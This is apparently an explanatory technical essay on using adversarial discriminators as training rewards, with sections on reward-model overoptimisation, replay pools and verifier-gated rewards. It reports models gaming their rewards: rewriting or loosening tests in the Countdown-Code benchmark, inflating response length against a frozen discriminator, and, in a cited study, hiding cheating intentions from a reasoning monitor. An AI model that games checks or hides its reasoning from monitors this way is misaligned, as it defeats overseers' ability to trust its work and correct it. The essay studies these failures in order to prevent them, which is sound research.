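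Measuring variety requires comparing many answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no score for individual outputs can reveal mode collapse, because the collapsed outputs are good on whatever the score measures. Reward can rise and the KL divergence can level off while variety disappears. A language model judge can detect part of the problem, but only if asked to assess diversity.

Packing might also work for language models. GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a discriminator could score them as a group and detect that they were all alike. It would also need groups of reference answers to the same prompt. A teacher model can supply these easily, but getting them from human experts is much more expensive.

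## How do generators exploit a discriminator?

A generator is trained to raise the discriminator's score, which it can sometimes do without producing better outputs. Such exploitation has three main causes. The generator may produce outputs unlike anything the discriminator was trained on. The discriminator may rely on a shortcut, a feature that separates the two collections but is unrelated to quality. Or the discriminator may lose the ability to recognise a trick it used to penalise. Each cause needs a different remedy, and every remedy has a drawback.

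### Outputs unlike the training data

An ideal discriminator's score is p/(p + q). For an output that appears in neither collection, this is 0/0, so the training data does not determine the score. A real network still returns a number by extending whatever pattern it learned from other outputs. Suppose a teacher's responses average 329 tokens, a student's average 320, and the discriminator learns to add 0.01 × (length − 325) to the score. Among ordinary responses, this term is a weak and harmless signal. But it adds 9.75 to the score of a 1,300-token response, even if the teacher never writes anything that long.

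Chi and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they froze the discriminator in their distillation method. They fine-tuned a student on GPT-5's responses, trained a discriminator against that fixed student for two passes through the data, then froze the discriminator and used its score as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, they reported no such growth in length over thousands of steps, although their standard schedule has only about 2,400 steps, a third of them preliminary.

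Runaway length is the only symptom the researchers describe, and it is the easiest to notice. They also reported only versions of each model with an acceptable response length. Co-training prevented the runaway, but even with this selection, the co-trained students' responses averaged between 201 and 263 tokens on a second set of prompts, compared with 149 for the teacher's.

A frozen discriminator's scores for familiar outputs also go out of date as the generator changes, as in the earlier example of the standing skeletons. A frozen reward model only has to extrapolate well, because people's preferences stay the same while the policy trains. A frozen discriminator might therefore fail sooner, though Chi and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

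### How fast a frozen reward model fails

The best measurements of this failure come from research on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as they optimise a policy harder against a frozen reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising, which they call overoptimisation.

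Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

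| Samples per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and drawing more samples beyond that point makes the chosen response worse on average. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

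The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy's errors are systematic on the outputs that optimisation favours. Random error would not produce this curve. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising, at half the proxy's rate.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Both policies were GPT-3 models, so this may not hold for current ones.

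Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They used information theory to derive a new law for proxies that learn from limited preference data, and it fits their results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

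In all three studies, the "true" score comes from another model, so people might notice a decline earlier or later than it appears in that score. The formulas describe reward models, and a frozen discriminator may follow a different curve.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that making the proxy larger is not always feasible, because it usually starts from a pretrained language model, and pretraining is expensive. The paper instead combines several reward models, so that an output has to score well with all or most of them. This multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

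### Shortcuts

A discriminator can also misjudge outputs like those it was trained on if it relies on a shortcut like the one Luc and colleagues feared in their label maps. The consequences depend on whether the generator can change the feature the discriminator relies on.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learned to manipulate objects from camera images by imitating human operators. They showed that discriminators tend to associate irrelevant visual features with the expert, after which the reward gives little useful guidance on the task. To prevent this, they constrained the discriminator's training so that it had to rely on features relevant to the task. Robots trained this way clearly outperformed those trained by behavioural cloning or ordinary adversarial imitation.

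The formula for the ideal score shows how a shortcut can make the score much less sensitive to everything else. Suppose that a good grip is three times as common in the expert's recordings as in the robot's, and a bad grip is a third as common. Based on grip alone, a recording with a good grip scores 0.75 and one with a bad grip scores 0.25. Now suppose that 99% of the expert's recordings have a blue background, compared with 1% of the robot's, and that background and grip are independent within each set. If the background isn't blue, the odds that a recording is the expert's fall by a factor of 99, so a good grip scores 0.029 and a bad one 0.003. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.026.

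*SeMAIL* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which the expert and the agent performed the same task in front of different video backgrounds. An earlier method passed information about the whole picture to the discriminator, which gave the agent scores near zero, and the agent did badly at the task. SeMAIL separates the moving body, here a simulated cheetah, from the rest of the scene and passes only information about the body to the discriminator. The scores were then close to one half. A discriminator that received no useful information would also return one half, so the score alone doesn't prove that the method worked. The more important result is that the agent learned the task better.

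If the generator can change the feature, it will do so to gain reward. Length is the usual example for language models. Co-training helps with length, because once the generator's lengths match the reference lengths, length no longer separates the collections or affects the ideal score. It doesn't help with the video backgrounds, which separate the collections no matter how often the discriminator is updated.

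The most direct remedy is to hide the feature from the discriminator with a feature map, but someone has to identify the shortcut first. The discriminator also can't penalise flaws in hidden features, so those features can deteriorate in the generator's outputs.

### Forgotten tricks

During co-training, a discriminator trained only on the generator's latest outputs can lose the ability to recognise older ones, and the generator can then return to them. This is the same cycling described earlier, but between tricks instead of poses.

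In *Escaping the Verifier*, the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies that each fooled the critic for a while. Cai and colleagues countered this with replay, the store of past answers described earlier. When they removed the store, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, which is about the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

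The fall of 5.9 points is more than twice its standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be noise from the choice of test problems. The evidence for cycling is less direct, since it consists of the critic's oscillating reward, and Cai and colleagues do not list the strategies themselves.

Replay takes little compute, but it slows the critic's learning about new tricks because half of its examples are old. Protection against any particular trick also weakens as the store grows. If the replayed examples are drawn evenly from the whole store, then after 300 steps only about one in 600 of the critic's examples comes from any one earlier step.

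### Persistent negatives

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested replay more thoroughly, as an addition to Chi and colleagues' method. A negative is a student response that the discriminator learns to score below the teacher's, and it is persistent if it stays in use after the student has changed. Each step of training goes as follows:

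1. The current student writes eight responses to each prompt.
2. The algorithm assembles 256 comparisons between a teacher response and a student response, half of them new and half from a pool of recent ones.
3. The discriminator updates on these comparisons.
4. The updated discriminator scores only the new responses, and the student learns from those scores.
5. The new comparisons enter the pool, which holds 4,096, and the oldest ones leave it.

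The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator needs no extra training computation. The student never trains on its old responses directly.

Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score for a response y to a prompt x is

log [teacher's frequency of y / frequency of y among the negatives] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. Changing the negatives therefore changes what the student is rewarded for. They describe a student that has just switched from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals. The table adds invented frequencies to that example and sets c(x) to zero.

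| Response | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Score without pool | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hallucinated | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1.50 | −0.92 |

With the pool, correct answers score highest and both faults score equally low. Without it, a hallucinated answer scores higher than a correct one, because the student now hallucinates less often than the teacher, so the reward would push the student back to hallucinating.

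The drawback is that the score no longer describes the current student. Suppose the teacher and the student both use two styles equally, but the student used to prefer the first, and 80% of the pool is still in that style. An ideal discriminator then gives the first style a score of −0.26 and the second 0.36, which pushes the student toward the second style even though its mix already matches the teacher's. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition and do not show that it holds in training.

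Two student models were trained on GPT-5's responses, with three random seeds each. Three language models judged the students' answers on four sets of prompts, and a score of 50 means the student's answers were as good as the reference answers. The table gives the average score over the four sets.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning | Discriminator without pool | Discriminator with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
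| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool raised the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points and helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these are not 24 independent tests, because the combinations share prompts and reference answers. On two of the judges' scores, the discriminator alone improved the Qwen student by half a point or less over fine-tuning, so in those cases the pool contributed more than the original method did.

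Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the student's, before each of 748 updates. This accuracy fell below 50% six times without the pool, with a low of 41.4%, and once with it, at 46.1%. Accuracy below 50% means the student was outscoring its teacher, a likely sign of a temporary exploit. These figures come from a single run. Average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool, so the discriminator could usually distinguish the students from the teacher.

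The pool covers only 16 steps, or about 2% of the run, so if a trick returned after 100 steps, the pool would hold no trace of its earlier use. The pool probably works more by smoothing the reward from one step to the next than by keeping old exploits. Cai and colleagues' store keeps everything but contains more out-of-date examples. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same task.

### Limiting the discriminator or the policy

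Gradient penalties, which Peng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used to stabilise training, also make it harder for a generator to raise its score through tiny changes. If the discriminator's slope never exceeds 1, moving an output by a distance of 0.1 can raise its score by at most 0.1. But the penalty applies only at the outputs sampled during training, so it doesn't limit the scores a frozen discriminator gives to outputs far from those samples. It also requires extra computation, and if it is too strong, it flattens the score differences the generator needs. For text, the penalty would have to apply to the vectors that represent words inside the network, because words are discrete.

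An information bottleneck limits how much information about each output the discriminator can use. The network compresses the output into a code, and training penalizes the amount of information in the code, so a feature is kept only if it improves the discriminator's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways to filter irrelevant signals out of reward models.

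A bottleneck seems less suited to the shortcuts described above. The background colour takes very little information to encode and separates the recordings almost perfectly, so the bottleneck would keep it and might discard the grip. For a known bias such as length, the survey reports that measuring and correcting the bias often works better than general-purpose robustness training.

The KL penalty limits the policy instead, keeping it close to outputs on which the score is still reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. It made the policy stop sooner but didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It also raised the proxy score there, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

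The penalty also discourages improvements, and the recent adversarial methods barely use it. Chi et al., Cai et al. and Ma et al. all set its weight to 0.001, so a KL divergence of 100 reduces the reward by only 0.1. Their methods therefore depend almost entirely on the discriminator keeping up with the policy. Because the penalty was so weak, the frozen-discriminator experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the 1,300-token responses.

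### Is co-training enough?

Wang, Tian and colleagues raise a more serious objection to relying on co-training. Any evaluator reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so it must give some good and bad outputs the same score. If the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other without outside grounding, they may end up with a shared blind spot. The scores would look stable, and the exploitation would be harder to find than the kind that produces a 1,300-token answer.

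Part of the survey's evidence comes from monitors that read a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that such a monitor was good at detecting cheating on programming tasks. But when the monitor became part of the training objective, models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning and went on cheating. The survey also cites a system that generated its own rewards and often failed to develop a reliable internal judge without human preference data.

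A discriminator differs somewhat from both cases because it has outside grounding in the reference examples, which the generator can't alter. The survey recommends training the evaluator adversarially as one way to avoid a shared blind spot. But the grounding is limited by what the discriminator can tell apart. If it can't distinguish a sound proof from a convincing false one, more reference proofs won't help.

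In *Escaping the Verifier*, the tie option let the policy and the critic collect a steady reward without improving. When Cai and colleagues removed replay or the critic's written reasoning, training ended with nothing but ties. This is a simple, easily detected version of the outcome the survey describes.

Even the full method probably rewarded many wrong answers. The critic returned a tie about 70% of the time, while the smallest model solved 41.3% of the DeepMath test problems. If both rates applied to the same problems, at least about 29% of the pairs would be ties between a correct expert answer and a wrong one. This estimate is rough because the tie rate comes from training and the accuracy from the test.

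However, the smallest model's accuracy did improve, as measured by a verifier not used in training. The critic was also still useful for choosing among the policy's answers, raising accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% when it picked from 16 in a knockout tournament. That would be very unlikely if the policy and critic had come to share all their mistakes.

Experiments that repeatedly retrain a reward model point to a similar middle position. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation decreased with each round of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, but it left the policy less room to improve. Retraining a reward model adds new judgements from the gold model, whereas updating a discriminator adds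 only new outputs to compare with the references, so co-training may reduce overoptimisation less.

The co-trained discriminator's score can't show whether the generator is really improving, because the score's meaning changes with every update. A falling reward may mean the generator has got worse or the discriminator has got better, and a steady reward could reflect real progress or a blind spot that both models share. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that neither model trains on.

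## What does a discriminator add to an incomplete verifier?

A model asked to fix a bug can pass every test by rewriting the whole program. The verifier gives this the same reward as a one-line fix, although a programmer would much prefer the one-line fix.

A verifier can also miss outright errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple example. A language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits and write out all twelve. The verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right gets the same reward as a fully correct one. The paper corrects the training with audits, which use labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

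If good examples are available, a discriminator is another way to cover what the verifier leaves out. RARO used its critic in place of a verifier. Damani and colleagues kept the verifier and added a discriminator for everything it doesn't check, in a method called VARL (verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning).

### Multiplying the two rewards

For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

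V(x, y) × D(φ(y), x)

where V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ extracts the properties to compare, and D estimates the probability that they came from a demonstration, which is a reference example for that prompt. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the verifier checks them.
2. Failing answers get a reward of 0. Passing answers get the discriminator's score.
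3. The discriminator trains on passing answers and demonstrations, but only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.
4. GRPO updates the policy.

The discriminator is trained only on answers that pass the verifier, so that it does not use capacity on recognising failures the verifier already catches. Half of these answers are recent and half are sampled at random from all earlier ones, so that the discriminator can still recognise tricks used in earlier answers.

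The average reward has a simple form. Let α be the pass rate. Failing answers contribute nothing, so

average reward = α × (average score among passing answers)

Now let π(z) be the frequency of feature value z among the passing answers and ρ(z) its frequency among the demonstrations. The ideal discriminator returns ρ/(ρ + π), so the average score among passing answers is

sum over z of π(z) × ρ(z) / (π(z) + ρ(z))

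Since (π + ρ)² − (π − ρ)² = 4πρ, each term equals

(π + ρ)/4 − (π − ρ)² / (4(π + ρ))

The frequencies π and ρ each sum to 1, so the first parts add up to 1/2. This leaves

average score = 1/2 − 1/4 × [sum over z of (π − ρ)²/(π + ρ)]

The sum in brackets is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 when the passing answers match the demonstrations and 2 when they do not overlap, so the average score lies between 0 and 1/2. For the three poses the divergence is 0.26, which gives the average of 0.435 found earlier.

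Training could sacrifice some accuracy for resemblance to human code, even though multiplication gives every failing answer a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues' claim that multiplication makes correctness the primary objective is therefore true of individual answers but not quite true of the policy as a whole. For example, a policy that rewrites every program might pass 90% of the time with an average score of 0.3, for an average reward of 0.27. A policy that makes small, human-looking edits might pass only 60% of the time but with an average score of 0.5, for an average reward of 0.30.

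The formula also assumes that the discriminator is recomputed for each policy. If the discriminator is frozen, the formula doesn't hold, and the policy does best by producing only the highest-scoring output. With the original scores for the three poses frozen, a generator that matched the reference frequencies would score 0.565, while one that produced only crouching skeletons would score 1. With recomputed scores, the same two generators would score 0.5 and 0.09. VARL's discriminator is between frozen and recomputed, since it updates often but not fully, and partly on old answers.

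The reward could use another increasing function of D. The table shows the reward for a passing answer under four options, each corresponding to a different divergence.

| Reward for a passing answer | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 | One of the two parts of Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.33 | 1 | 9.95 | Squared Hellinger |
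| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Vincze–Le Cam |

The log-odds in the first row would give a correct but unusual answer a negative reward. A failing answer earns 0, so the policy would earn more by failing. The rewards in the next two rows are never negative, but they have no upper limit, so one extreme score can dominate a batch. Using D itself avoids both problems.

### Smaller bug fixes

The bug-fixing data came from RunBugRun, a collection of submissions to programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a buggy program, tests and a fix written by a person. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for testing, with no problem appearing in both sets.

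VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as training on the verifier alone. But its fixes had a significantly lower edit distance, meaning they changed less of the original program. The prompt included an instruction not to rewrite everything from scratch, but the verifier's reward didn't depend on following it, and the model trained on the verifier alone still rewrote programs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human fixes produced small edits that often failed.

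In one published example, a buggy program stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used a bitwise operator instead of the power operator. The fine-tuned model corrected only the second mistake. The model trained on the verifier alone wrote a new program that was also wrong. VARL corrected both mistakes and changed almost nothing else.

Edit distance is easy to calculate, so someone could have subtracted it from the reward instead of using a discriminator. That would favour the smallest edit that works, whereas a discriminator favours edits like those people make, but the results might be similar. Bug fixing is therefore a convenient test of the method, but it may not need a discriminator.

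### Stories that are not all ominous

Stories are a better example of something that is hard to define. Damani and colleagues trained a Llama model on 25,000 highly rated stories from a collection of Reddit writing prompts. No real verifier exists for stories, so a Gemini model compared two stories and passed the better one. GPT-5.5 judged the final results with a different prompt.

The discriminator compared descriptions of the stories without receiving the stories themselves. Another Gemini model described each story under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Each description had at most three sentences.

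VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better, but it made the stories much more alike. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method.

To measure this more generally, Damani and colleagues had a language model label each story on 15 features, such as tone, tense, genre and type of ending. They calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every story has the same label and highest if all the labels are equally common. Stories from the model trained on the judge alone had the lowest entropy and were the furthest from the human stories. Stories from the model trained with VARL stayed varied and close to the human ones.

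This is direct evidence that an adversarial reward can preserve variety in a modern language model. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because several of the 15 features, including tone, plot structure and originality, also appear in the descriptions the discriminator saw during training. The measurement therefore partly repeats the training objective. Variety in aspects that neither the descriptions nor the labels mention, such as the choice of names, could still have disappeared.

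Training on the discriminator alone kept the model's stories close to the human ones but improved the win rate only slightly. Fine-tuning on the human stories lowered the win rate and moved the model's stories further from the human ones, because they lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to compounding mistakes, as in behavioural cloning.

They also tried giving the discriminator the full text of each story instead of Gemini's description. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as training went on. Co-training should in principle have corrected this, but the policy seems to have kept overshooting. Training was less stable than with the descriptions, and the judge's reward was lower. The descriptions hid length from the discriminator, but they also introduced another model to exploit,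 since a policy could learn to write stories that Gemini describes favourably.

### A test the model can rewrite

Countdown-Code is a benchmark designed to give a model an opportunity to cheat. The model receives two files. It must fill in the first with an expression that combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and return the second, which contains the test, unchanged. The training reward depends on whether the solution passes the model's returned copy of the test, so a model can get the full reward by altering the test to accept anything. A separate measure checks the solution against the original test. The hacking rate is the difference between the average reward and the average score on this separate measure.

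Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 15,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 800. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them were examples of cheating. All the methods started from a version of the model fine-tuned on these demonstrations. The discriminator received the two files but not the model's reasoning.

Training on the verifier alone quickly taught the model to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy reached by training on the original test, with a hacking rate of about 1%. Fine-tuning alone and the discriminator alone led to little hacking but also little improvement in accuracy. So the discriminator discouraged cheating, but the model also needed the verifier's reward to learn to solve the puzzles.

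The formula for the ideal score helps explain how a discriminator can discourage cheating even when some demonstrations cheat. Suppose the only feature that matters is whether an answer altered the test.

| Share of passing answers that cheat | Score, cheating answer | Score, honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Hacking rose briefly around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to classify it as the policy's output. This fits the first row. The last row is puzzling, however, because an ideal discriminator would reward rare cheating until it made up 10% of passing answers, its share in the demonstrations. The stored answers from around step 30 may have kept the score for cheating low. The policy may also have cheated too rarely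 to learn that cheating is rewarded. The theory predicts more cheating than this, so it doesn't guarantee that the result would happen again.

If most of the demonstrations had cheated, the same reward would have encouraged cheating. Damani and colleagues caution that their results do not mean VARL will always prevent reward hacking. The abstract listed for ICML 2026 mentions the bug fixes and stories but not this benchmark.

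### Why the KL penalty didn't help

A simpler approach is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train it on the verifier with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version. Damani and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On Countdown-Code, the hacking rate was above 96% with all three. On stories, the heaviest penalty preserved some of the human character but limited the gain in win rate, and the model's stories were still further from the human ones than VARL's were.

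They point out that the penalty works on individual tokens, and an answer with an altered test can share most of its tokens with an honest one. By a rough calculation, the penalty for cheating is also small compared with the reward. If the starting model cheats 10% of the time, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of log 10, or about 2.3. At a weight of 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.023, while passing the test adds 1.

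A much heavier penalty might have stopped the cheating. But if the starting model finds an honest solution to a puzzle 10% of the time, learning to find one every time also incurs a penalty of 2.3. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, whether towards cheating or towards solving the puzzle. A discriminator can treat the two differently because most of the demonstrations are honest.

### Adding instead of multiplying

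Another option is to add the discriminator's reward to the verifier's, as Peng and colleagues did with their motion priors. The table compares the two approaches on a Countdown-Code puzzle, using invented discriminator scores.

| Answer | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Altered test | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

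If the policy can't yet solve the puzzle, adding the verifier and discriminator rewards gives it twice as much for cheating as for an honest attempt, while multiplying them gives it almost nothing for cheating. Damani and colleagues found that multiplication did substantially better on Countdown-Code. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, where the two rewards rarely conflict because a small edit that works also tends to look human.

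Even with the product, an altered test receives a slightly higher reward than an honest failure. This can matter in GRPO, whose standard version divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a group with seven failures and one altered test, the altered test would be reinforced equally whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5. Damani and colleagues left out this division, following recent practice, which may have helped limit cheating.

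Multiplication also has a drawback. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, they all get a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them even if some are better than others. A sum would still reward the better attempts.

Damani and colleagues list three limitations of their method. Training against a changing discriminator is unstable, and their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. The choice of features strongly affects what the policy learns to match. Finally, they assume both a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations in their experiments, so they leave scarce demonstrations and noisy verifiers to future work.

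### Live musical accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses an added reward to train a model that plays chords while a person plays a melody. The model must choose each chord before hearing the note that goes with it. An earlier system, ReaLchords, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for chords that fit the melody. It tended to repeat a few safe chords, which fit well but are dull to play with.

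The new reward is

coherence + rule penalties + adversarial reward

with equal weights. The coherence reward comes from learned models that estimate how well the chords fit the melody. The rule penalties apply to faults such as invalid output, long silences and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The adversarial reward is −log(1 − D), where D compares the policy's chords with those in human-written songs.

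Wu and colleagues also had to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five. After that, they updated it only when the recent adversarial reward averaged more than 1. A single set of chords gets a reward of 1 when D is about 0.63, so from then on the discriminator trained only when the policy was more or less fooling it. In total, the discriminator updated 67 times and the policy 1,000 times.

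The table shows results on melodies from the test set and from a separate collection that the models had not trained on. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the effective number of distinct chord sequences.

| Chords | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
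| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New method, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New method | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity back to about the human level without reducing harmony. Over three runs on the test set, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gain well beyond the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1). Harmony also rose, but by only slightly more than its standard deviation with the discriminator (0.017), so that gain is less certain. The supervised model's output was more varied than the human songs, but many of its chords didn't fit the melody.

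Doubling the weight on the discriminator lowered harmony on the test set to 0.456 and diversity slightly, to 26.3. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also lowered both, harmony to 0.467 and diversity to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that this discriminator began to memorise particular pairs of melody and chords. VARL's discriminator does receive the prompt, so whether to include the input probably depends on the task and the amount of data.

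With all the rule penalties removed, the policy learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords. No human-written song contains such sequences, so a discriminator should have rejected them easily. It may have been updated too rarely, or the coherence reward may have outweighed it. Either way, the explicit rule was more reliable for a fault that someone could describe exactly.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They gave the new method the highest average rating on all three questions, and rated it significantly higher than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the study did not include the version without a discriminator, and ReaLchords had trained on only one of the three song collections, so the ratings are stronger evidence for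 the whole system than for the discriminator.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

In mathematics, a verifier that checks the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, used a discriminator to fill this gap. They cut the model's reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens, and a second language model judged whether each slice was sound. The policy's reward is

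(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (share of slices judged sound)

A correct answer with nine sound slices out of ten earns 1.9. A wrong answer with the same reasoning score earns 0.9, so the policy can learn from its better attempts even when every answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned this discriminator on verdicts from o4-mini, then trained it alongside the policy with two rewards. One is the usual reward for separating reference slices from the policy's, and the other is for verdicts that agree with the correctness of the final answer. The agreement reward is noisy. If one faulty slice out of ten leads to a wrong answer, a discriminator that rejects only that slice agrees with the outcome on one slice, while one that rejects every slice agrees on all ten.

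The main experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.5 to 7.3 points and the larger one's by 2.3 to 10.0. These gains are measured against the models before any reinforcement learning, so they overstate the discriminator's effect. The following table shows the contributions separately for the smaller model on AIME, a competition for school students.

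| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed, general-purpose critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a fixed discriminator, fine-tuned on o4-mini's verdicts | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Co-trained, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained, reward for spotting reference slices only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Co-trained, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

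On the 2024 problems, the full method beat training on the final answer by 5.0 points. The fixed discriminator, which never learned to tell reference reasoning from the policy's, accounts for 2.3 of those points, and co-training added the other 2.7. Each figure averages 30 runs, which reduces sampling noise, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem. All three co-trained versions beat the fixed discriminator in both years, so co-training probably has a real but modest effect.

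In its published verdicts, the discriminator correctly rejected an argument that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares, which is false for 4 itself. But it also rejected a slice in which the model tried a pattern and noticed that it didn't hold, which is a normal part of solving a problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 depended on slice length. It was about 61% with slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but only 57.4% with 160 and 56.8% with 1,440. Liu and colleagues explain that short slices often contain no error, while very long ones nearly always contain at least one.

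Training took 19 hours with this method, compared with 16 for the final-answer reward alone. In a further test, Liu and colleagues stopped the model after three slices and trained it on the discriminator's verdicts alone. It reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours, slightly higher than with the final-answer reward. They suggest that this approach could extend to mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically, but the test used problems with known answers.

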